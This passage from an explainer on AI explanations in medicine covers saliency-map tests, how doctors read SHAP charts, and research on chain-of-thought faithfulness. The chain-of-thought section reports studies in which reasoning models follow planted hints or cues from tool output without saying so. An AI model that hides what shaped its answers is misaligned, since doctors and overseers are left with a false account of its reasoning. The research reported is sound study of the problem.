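The simplest explanation for a neural network is the gradient, which measures the effect of a slight change in an input. It can be exact but unstable. Suppose a score equals the larger of two numbers, one from blood tests and one from vital signs. If the blood test number is 0.50 and the vital signs number is 0.51, the score is 0.51, and the gradient attributes it entirely to the vital signs. If the blood test number rises to 0.52, the score barely changes, but the gradient now attributes it entirely to the blood tests. Shapley values with a baseline of zero hardly move, going from 0.25 to 0.265 for the blood tests and from 0.26 to 0.255 for the vital signs. The two methods disagree in both cases, but neither is wrong, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and Shapley values divide up the whole score.

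Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how much explanation methods disagree on real X-rays. They trained two networks of different designs and explained their outputs with LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap, or saliency map, from gradients at a late layer of the network. For each heatmap, the researchers calculated how concentrated the highlighting was on the chest, then checked whether the methods ranked the X-rays in the same order by this measure. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

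| Methods compared | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

LIME was the outlier for one network and Grad-CAM for the other, so a hospital can't assume that a method it trusts with one network will be trustworthy with another. Even the higher figures may overstate agreement, because two heatmaps can be equally concentrated on the chest but highlight different lungs.

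It is hard to tell which explanation method is right, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare them with. One common test deletes inputs in order of their supposed importance and checks how quickly the output changes. Another checks whether the explanation overlaps with the part of the input known to matter. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that these tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree about the same explanation.

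### Whether a heatmap depends on the model

If destroying a model doesn't change a heatmap, the heatmap can't be explaining the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

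Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that traces outlines. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, even though the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original heatmap. Someone judging the heatmap by eye could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

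Rudin describes a related fault, in which one photograph of a dog produces nearly the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Papers usually show only the heatmap for the correct label, so readers don't notice the similarity.

Later work found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was known where a good heatmap should point. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so failing the 2018 test does not prove that a method is unreliable. Passing it is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM passed again in 2026, when Chapagai and colleagues randomised their networks' last layers, but it did badly in their other tests.

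### Whether a heatmap points to the disease

In medical imaging, researchers usually test a heatmap by asking radiologists to mark a finding and checking whether the heatmap highlights the same place. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a study of seven common heatmap methods for chest X-rays. The study, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), found that the gap between Grad-CAM and humans was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM also located findings less accurately when the network was less confident, which is when a radiologist would most want help.

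Three-dimensional scans seem to be harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a conventional network without knowing which method produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. However, the study was promoting a rival method and relied on a single radiologist's ratings.

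The 2026 results from Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the problem remains. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap lay inside the marked area 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The rate also varied by disease. The heart is large and in a predictable place, and the convolutional network's rate for enlarged hearts was 96.4% at the hospital that supplied the training images. Its rate for thickening of the lung lining in Hanoi was 5.3%.

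These tests measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue that a radiologist's marks show how a person would justify the diagnosis, while the correct explanation of a model has to come from the model. In the earlier example of the chest drain, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the tube would count as a miss. A miss can mean that the heatmap misrepresents the network or that the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Yet in a review that Jin and colleagues cite, 62 of 181 papers that measured the quality of a new explanation method used plausibility to do so.

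For catching errors, it matters more whether strange heatmaps tend to accompany wrong advice. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at the training hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi, where between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false. At the training hospital, the concentration of the heatmap on the chest separated true from false findings with an AUROC of 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer, about chance. The distance between the network's score and its threshold separated them better, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector that already used this distance did not improve its AUROC by more than 0.011 at any hospital.

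For the convolutional network, the relationship even reversed. Once the detector had taken the score into account, more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. A detector set up at the training hospital therefore performed worse in Hanoi with the heatmap measure than without it.

These results are stronger evidence against automatic error detection than against radiologists' use of heatmaps. The measure records only whether the highlighting falls on the chest, and no radiologist looked at the heatmaps to judge the advice. If a heatmap highlights a chest drain, which lies inside the chest, a radiologist might spot a mistake that the measure would miss.

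### When an approximation is good enough

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply to critics such as Rudin that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgement. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists using an AI tool were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heatmaps than without them, and a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. They accept that explanations can reduce accuracy in other settings and call for more research into when explanations help.

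An approximate explanation can also expose a fault in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME gave large weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of its data, so its accuracy on the test data didn't show how well it would do on other messages. A developer who saw the same irrelevant words in many explanations would notice the problem even if the weights were inexact and some of the explanations were wrong.

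A doctor deciding about one patient needs the explanation to be right about that patient, not just accurate on average across many patients. The doctor also has to assume that the tool's builders meant the explanation to be accurate, because people can deliberately make explanations misleading.

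## Errors in explanations written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap or a list of Shapley values. The model writes these sentences as it writes everything else, by repeatedly picking a likely next word given all the text so far. No separate program derives them from the calculations that produced the answer, and nothing in the process compares them with those calculations.

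### Reasons before or after the answer

Suppose a doctor pastes the notes of a patient with chest pain into a language model and asks whether the patient probably has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The model might answer "yes" and then write a rationale. The rationale cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer came first. The model generates a rationale that fits the notes and the answer already given, so if it had answered "no", it would probably have written reasons for "no".

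In chain of thought, the model writes step-by-step reasoning before its answer rather than after it. The reasoning can then affect the answer, because the model takes it as input. But the notes are also part of the input, so a detail in them can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that the prompt often determines a model's answer early. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to predict whether a model would use a hint in its prompt. Predictions based on the model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning were as good as those of a second language model that read all the reasoning. The written reasoning may still affect the answer, but its length is a poor guide to how much of it the model needed.

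Users may not see the chain of thought. GPT-5.5 provides a summary of its reasoning, which can omit reasons that were in the chain of thought. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, collected these summaries for 1,000 tasks at low and high settings for how much the model reasons. The median summary had 74 words at the low setting and 248 at the high one, and more than 100 tasks at each setting had no summary.

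### Missing reasons and false statements

Suppose the patient's notes include the comment "consultant suspects embolism", and this comment leads the model to answer "yes". The rationale mentions only her fast pulse and swollen calf. Both are in the notes, but the rationale is unfaithful because it leaves out the comment. The doctor may then treat the answer as a second opinion that independently supports the consultant's, even though the consultant's opinion led the model to that answer.

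The explanation might instead misstate a fact, for example by giving her blood oxygen as 88% when the notes record 98%. The doctor can catch that error by checking the notes, but the notes don't show that the consultant's comment influenced the model. To find that, someone would have to delete the comment and run the model again. Either error can affect the final decision. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) warn in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* that helpful explanations of wrong answers can make people perform worse.

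### Citations

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, its details are wrong, or it does not support the sentence. For example, an explanation might cite a real guideline for the claim that a normal pulse rules out an embolism when the guideline contains no such advice.

To measure how often GPT-5.5's sources exist, Mobini and colleagues asked it for 20 references relevant to each of 1,000 published papers, without letting it search, and then looked for the references in bibliographic databases. They verified 78.3% of them at the low reasoning setting and 84.8% at the high one. At the low setting, the rate ranged from 53.3% to 85.6% across research fields. References they could not find may still exist, and a tool that can search would probably do better. But if each reference has an independent 84.8% chance of being verified, all five references in a rationale would be verified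 only about 44% of the time.

A doctor can expose an invented reference with one search, but has to read a real one to discover that it does not support the claim. As models invent fewer sources, a larger share of the remaining citation errors may therefore involve real but irrelevant sources, which take longer to detect.

Descriptions of checking in a model's summary are weak evidence that its references are correct. Some of GPT-5.5's summaries described repeated checks of titles and authors, although the model had no database to check them against. Mobini and colleagues found that, at a given reasoning setting, responses whose summaries described more checking did not consistently have a higher share of verified references.

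### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know the real reason for a model's answer, so they introduce a known one. They add a hint to a question, keep the cases where the hint changes the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Using this method in 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

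In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. When further training made models use hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

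Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. When a model switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning openly depended on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and varied little with model size.

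These figures exclude a hint that only reordered the options. With the other five hints, the models switched in roughly a third of runs, so about one run in ten had an unacknowledged switch.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge had a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters a great deal, because Young also graded the same responses by searching for keywords such as "professor" and passing those without a match to a panel of three language models:

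| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes in this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag marks this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

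The professor hint ranks second from bottom by one method and top by the other. If a chain of thought names the professor and then argues from biology, it passes a keyword search, but a judge may not count it as presenting the professor as the reason.

When a model acknowledges a hint only in its reasoning, someone who reads only the answer does not see the acknowledgement. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for hint-related words. When a model had followed a hint, these words appeared only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time, in both texts 32.4%, and in neither 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any of these words. The 55.4% is rough because the keywords include "source" and "consistent", which a long chain of thought may contain for other reasons.

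In a hospital tool, an influence such as the consultant's comment may well be in a record that the model retrieves rather than in the doctor's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location of such an influence makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, tasks such as advising on a county vote about resettling refugees. A cue about the user's preferences appeared either in the user's message or in text from a tool, and was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

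For answers that followed the preference, they then counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is a stricter test than whether the reasoning mentions the preference. For all 15 models, the rate was lower when the cue came from a tool and when the model had to infer the preference. It was 8 to 77 percentage points lower for cues from tools than for cues from messages.

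The share of all cases with an unrecorded influence is

u = a(1 − v)

where a is the share of answers that follow the cue and v is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. In this experiment, a was between 43% and 58% in every condition. If a is 50% and v falls from 80% to 20%, u rises from 10% to 40%, although the answers follow the cue no more often than before. For all 15 models, u was higher when the cue came from a tool than when it came in a message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference in u by at most 7 percentage points. These were questions of opinion, so the rates may differ for a diagnosis.

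The rates at which models acknowledge misleading hints may not apply to helpful ones either. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models also give unfaithful explanations when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for such explanations on ordinary test questions, for example when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

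### Editing the rationale

Another kind of test changes the reasoning but not the question. In the embolism case, a researcher could change "oxygen is 88%" to "oxygen is 98%" in the chain of thought and have the model answer again. If it still answers "yes", that sentence probably did not affect its answer.

Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 how a model's chain of thought affects its answer by cutting the chain short, paraphrasing it and inserting mistakes. Young reports that the effect varied substantially between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) also reports that models can reach the correct answer even when the reasoning breaks off early or contains errors.

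But an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If the fast pulse and the swollen calf are each enough for a "yes", removing only one of them does not change the answer, even though the model may have used both. If the answer does change, the model used the text, but the text may still omit the consultant's comment.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combine a hint with an edit to measure how much of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer with prompt x and chain of thought c. Adding the hint gives a new prompt, x_h, and the model writes a new chain of thought, c_h. They then mix the old and new texts and average over many questions:

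direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original prompt and reasoning, 30% with the hint and the original reasoning, and 35% with the new reasoning and no hint. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points, and the indirect effect is 25.

Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint from a professor had an indirect effect for all three small models and all three tasks in their main experiment, even though the new reasoning did not mention the hint. In the embolism case, the consultant's comment could similarly lead the model to write more about the swollen calf, which could raise the probability of "yes". The argument about the calf would be a real part of how the model reached its answer, but the doctor would not learn what prompted it.

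### Changing the input

Researchers can also change a detail of the case and check whether the explanation reflects the change. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a test that inserts words until the answer changes, then checks whether the explanation mentions at least one of the inserted words. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) simplifies the test by having a language model put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb.

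Suppose that adding "anxious" to "woman with chest pain" changes a model's answer from "embolism" to "panic attack". If the new explanation mentions only her normal heart tracing and not her anxiety, it fails the test. If the answer stays the same, the test gives no result.

A rationale can also fail the test unfairly. If the inserted word is "anxious" and the rationale refers to the patient's "distress", a search for the inserted word will miss it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that the original test checks for matching words and leaves matching meanings to later work. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* acknowledges that an inserted word can also shift the model's focus to another part of the input, and a rationale about that part could then be correct.

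### When a missing mention is not a false rationale

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly class incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that affects a calculation spread across a large network, so a chain of thought may report some real influences and omit others. Their own hint test classed at least 80% of chains of thought from the three small models as unfaithful. But when they replaced such chains of thought with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint. A chain of thought could therefore affect the answer even when it omitted the hint.

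They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For hints in data tags or visual marks, sampling more chains made little difference.

This supports the claim that some omissions come from brevity, but it is less reassuring for a doctor, who usually reads only one rationale. If each of 16 rationales has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one will mention it about 90% of the time, but a doctor who reads just one won't see the hint 87% of the time. A rationale that leaves out the consultant's comment can mislead the doctor whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

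As with heatmaps, nobody has the correct explanation to check these tests against, so *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats every current measure as a proxy. The judges also make mistakes. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used found only 31% of real mentions of the hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Their conclusions held when they repeated the tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint.

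### Tracing an error to one step

Producing an explanation can take several steps. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations of a language model's internal parts, not of its advice on a case. A program called a sparse autoencoder first splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each meant to respond to one concept. A language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it, such as "mathematical terms". Finally, a scoring program tests whether the description distinguishes those passages from others.

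A bad description can result from a fault in either of the first two steps. If the passages have nothing in common, the autoencoder has failed and no description could be right. If they share a pattern that the description omits, the language model has failed. Researchers can use the software DECODE to tell these failures apart by comparing similar features in pairs, checking descriptions against the passages, and then assigning each failure to a step.

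Comparing explanations in pairs reveals errors that can't be seen in any single explanation. One autoencoder feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The explanations were accurate, but the autoencoder had divided the words arbitrarily.

Three experts used DECODE on 16,384 features from the language model Gemma 2. They classed 45% to 51% as well explained and 43% to 46% as having no coherent pattern, which is a failure of the autoencoder. Only 5% to 9% had a pattern that the description missed. Better instructions for the language model that writes the descriptions would therefore not fix most of the failures, but retraining the autoencoder might.

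The classification of any one feature is much less certain. Each expert assigned a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with 233 features that one of them had labelled with a language model's help. They used macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories and equals 1 for a perfect match. The results from individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, and the combined results from all three scored 0.62. Classification using only automatic scores reached 0.36, and it wrongly classified 58% of the features that had no coherent pattern as well explained.

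A hospital could trace errors in a similar way if its tool retrieves notes, reasons about them and then summarises the reasoning. If the summary gives a patient's oxygen saturation as 88% and the notes record 98%, staff could compare the retrieved text with the full reasoning to find where the number changed.

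## Errors in reading the explanation

An explanation with no errors can still leave a doctor with a false idea of how a tool works. Suppose a sepsis alert comes with the list "heart rate +0.20, temperature +0.10, age −0.05", and every number is correct. The doctor may not look at the list, or may misunderstand the numbers. A doctor who understands them may still assume something the numbers don't show, such as that heart rate matters most for every patient. A doctor who makes any of these mistakes may also feel sure they understand the tool, and so see no reason to check. These errors all occur before the doctor decides whether to follow the advice.

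### Looking at the explanation

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive care doctors looked. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then displayed advice from a fictitious AI tool with four explanations: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important factors, and the three training cases that most influenced the advice. The recommended dose was dangerously high or low for two of the six patients.

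The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per patient, compared with 704 when it was safe. The explanations did not clearly get more attention, averaging 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra fixations on the screen almost entirely to the recommended dose. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI displays as when looking at the patient, the chart and the monitor.

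With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a real increase in attention to the explanations. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they contained no extra clue that something was wrong. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for a doctor to recognise without help. The results show that doctors can become suspicious of advice without studying its explanation more closely, but they might still notice an explanation that was itself strange.

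Doctors can look at an explanation for a long time without finding it useful. The doctors rated the training cases the least useful explanation, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but looked at them the most relative to the space they took up. They may have looked more because the training cases had more text to read.

### Understanding the numbers

SHAP charts often use log-odds, a scale on which the +0.20 for heart rate would raise a predicted risk of 10% to only about 12%. If the chart uses probability instead, +0.20 means that the patient's heart rate raised the predicted risk by 20 percentage points. A doctor who read the log-odds value as a probability would overestimate the effect about tenfold.

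Even people who build models often can't say what the numbers in an explanation mean. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and others with machine learning experience about a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Some saw SHAP charts. Others saw charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so that a person can read the model directly. All had a tutorial. When asked what the score axis represented in the explanation of a single prediction, 5.6% described it accurately, 16.4% described it partly, 23.4% just repeated the axis title, and 54.6% did not understand it. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers.

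Participants could still use the charts for simpler tasks, such as finding the third most important input. They did this more accurately with the GAM than with SHAP, and found it less demanding. But the two groups saw explanations of different models, so the way SHAP draws charts may not be the only cause of these differences.

Non-programmers disagree about whether SHAP charts are readable. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts require from explanations under EU data protection law. One participant said that SHAP helped them understand the model, another found the chart "too difficult for me", and two thought it might mislead people. One participant pointed out that customers can contest a decision even if they don't understand the explanation. For example, a refused borrower who sees "income" at the top of a chart can ask the bank to check the income on file without knowing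 how SHAP works.

### Filling the gaps

A heatmap leaves the radiologist to work out what the network detected in the highlighted area, but people also add information to charts that contain much more detail. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 members of the British public. They used models of disease risk that were simple enough to explain exactly, so no misunderstanding could come from an unfaithful explanation. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

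- the model itself, as a decision tree or a formula
- a bar chart of how important each factor was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person would change with two of the factors
- a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would lead to a different result

For each explanation, participants judged two statements and could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the bar chart might rank body mass index and insulin among the important factors, and the statement might be that increasing both would increase the predicted risk. The right answer is "cannot infer", because the bars show how much a factor matters but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk.

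Participants understood the bar chart and the map best but also over-interpreted them most. They found the counterfactual and the model itself harder to understand but over-interpreted them less. Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are less alert to the limits of an explanation they find easy. The answer options could account for some of this pattern. Someone who doesn't understand a formula may answer "cannot infer" to both statements, which is wrong for the first and right for the second. The statements also differed between kinds of explanation, and some may have been more tempting than others.

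A common mistake is to treat an attribution as advice about what to change. The preliminary results in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) suggest that people think Shapley values tell them how to get a different result, although these people can't predict what the algorithm will do when an input changes. Counterfactuals helped them make such predictions but made them worse at working out how the algorithm would treat other cases, perhaps because counterfactuals draw attention to the few factors a person can change.

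A reader can also mistake a cause inside the model for a cause in the world. Martens and colleagues note that even data scientists who know causal inference have trouble with this, and that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". In the sepsis example, a fast heart rate raised the score. A drug that slows the heart might lower the score, but it would not treat the infection.

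Readers also need to notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) studied 23 doctors, nurses and other staff who used CORONET, a tool that advises whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19. CORONET assesses only how severe the COVID-19 is, so it may recommend sending home a patient who needs to stay because of recent chemotherapy. Its SHAP chart has bars for the factors the model used, but none for chemotherapy. Wysocki and colleagues say that staff often overlook limits of this kind. They also suspect that some staff did not realise that the bars explain one patient's score and can come in a different order for the next patient.

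When a chart looks odd, people may invent a reason for it. In a smaller study, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists explore the same income data after planting several faults in it. They had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike at 38 in the charts. Only four of the 11 noticed a problem. One of the others commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." In the survey, another participant approved of a model that rated widowed people as more likely to be high earners, saying that widowed people inherit assets.

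*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, uses the term "knowledge shields" for arguments that let people keep an oversimplified idea when the evidence goes against it. A person can therefore hold on to a false idea even if later explanations contradict it.

### Predicting the tool's decisions

Researchers can test whether people understand a tool by asking them to predict its output for new cases, a method called forward simulation. Baer and colleagues used it to test how correct an explanation has to be for people to learn from it. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that took up 15% of its length. The rest of the line was random, with peaks and valleys of about the same size, so nobody could tell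 by eye which one determined the class.

A heatmap over the line supposedly showed which part of the line the AI had based its answer on. Baer and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a level of heatmap correctness. At 100%, the heatmap covered the right peak or valley, apart from some added noise. At 85%, 70% and 55%, they shifted it sideways so that only that percentage of the highlighted area was correct. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, so participants had to work out that the AI was distinguishing peaks from valleys. They practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

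| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy of predictions | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at the 70% and 55% levels than at 100%. It was also lower at 70% than at 85%, a statistically significant difference, but did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues think there is a threshold between 70% and 100% below which people learn almost nothing, but four levels are too few to locate it.

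Some participants worked out how to predict the AI and others did not, which the averages do not show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

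Some people predicted well but could not describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one, such as an overall trend in the line, and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have had the right idea but struggled to put an abstract pattern into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without learning what the AI was doing.

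A person who misreads an explanation may not be found out for a long time. Suppose a radiologist thinks the pneumothorax tool detects the edge of the lung when it actually detects chest drains. As long as most patients with a visible lung edge also have a drain, the radiologist will usually predict the tool's output correctly. The mistake will show only with an unusual patient, such as one who has a drain but no pneumothorax, and the tool will be wrong about that patient.

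Knowing the rule did not always enable people to predict the AI's answers either. With fully correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 people who described the rule correctly also predicted at least 16 answers. With 85% correct heatmaps, only eight of 17 did, perhaps because a slightly misplaced heatmap makes a known rule harder to apply. Another 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, saying for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas", and did not mention the line beneath it. They may not have understood that the heatmap was meant to show them where to look.

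### Whether more faithful explanations are easier to understand

Explanations that score well for faithfulness do not always help people understand the model better, though developers often choose a method on that assumption. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, a large loss of correctness prevented people from learning how the AI worked, but raising correctness from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and 28 of 51 people did not reach the 16-answer mark even with perfect heatmaps. The misreadings that Xuan and colleagues recorded also involved perfectly faithful explanations.

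Earlier studies that compared real explanation methods found an even weaker connection. According to Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues had people predict an AI's output from heatmaps in several image tasks and found no clear link between the heatmaps' correctness scores and how accurately people predicted. On some datasets, people did worse with the more correct heatmaps. But the methods also differed in how complicated their heatmaps looked, and people can often guess an image classifier's output just by recognising the object.

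Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by controlling correctness directly and using meaningless lines, but this made the experiment less realistic. Real attribution methods make more varied errors than a sideways shift, and radiologists know far more about lungs than participants could know about random lines. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a 55% correct heatmap is worse than none. The simulated AI was always right, so a faithful heatmap also pointed to the true evidence. With a real tool, a faithful heatmap may reveal that the model relies on something irrelevant, and the experiment did not test whether people would notice.

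A more basic objection is that doctors don't have to predict an AI's answers in their work. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a real decision often take mental shortcuts. They showed people photographs of meals and had a simulated AI judge whether the fat content was above a certain level. Its explanation was either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People who had to predict the AI's answers trusted and preferred the similar meals. People who used the AI's advice to judge the fat content themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, although they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals.

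Baer and colleagues accept that success at predicting an AI may not carry over to decisions. They still treat it as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that does not help people predict a simple AI when they are concentrating is unlikely to help them in practice. This is reasonable where people have no other knowledge to draw on. But an expert might recognise an absurd reason in one patient's case without being able to predict the tool in general.

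### The feeling of understanding

People are poor judges of how well they understand a mechanism. In experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, people thought they knew how everyday objects such as zips and bicycles work, but lost confidence when they had to explain them in detail. This overconfidence is called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a later study by Chromik and colleagues that found the same effect with AI. After reading explanations, people felt that they understood a model but were bad at predicting its decisions in new cases.

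*Irresponsible Counselors* argues that language models make the illusion more likely because they arrange reasons and consequences in a neat sequence, use familiar examples and sound confident. A person who feels an issue is already clear is less likely to check the answer elsewhere. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the finding that people read most into the explanations they find easiest.

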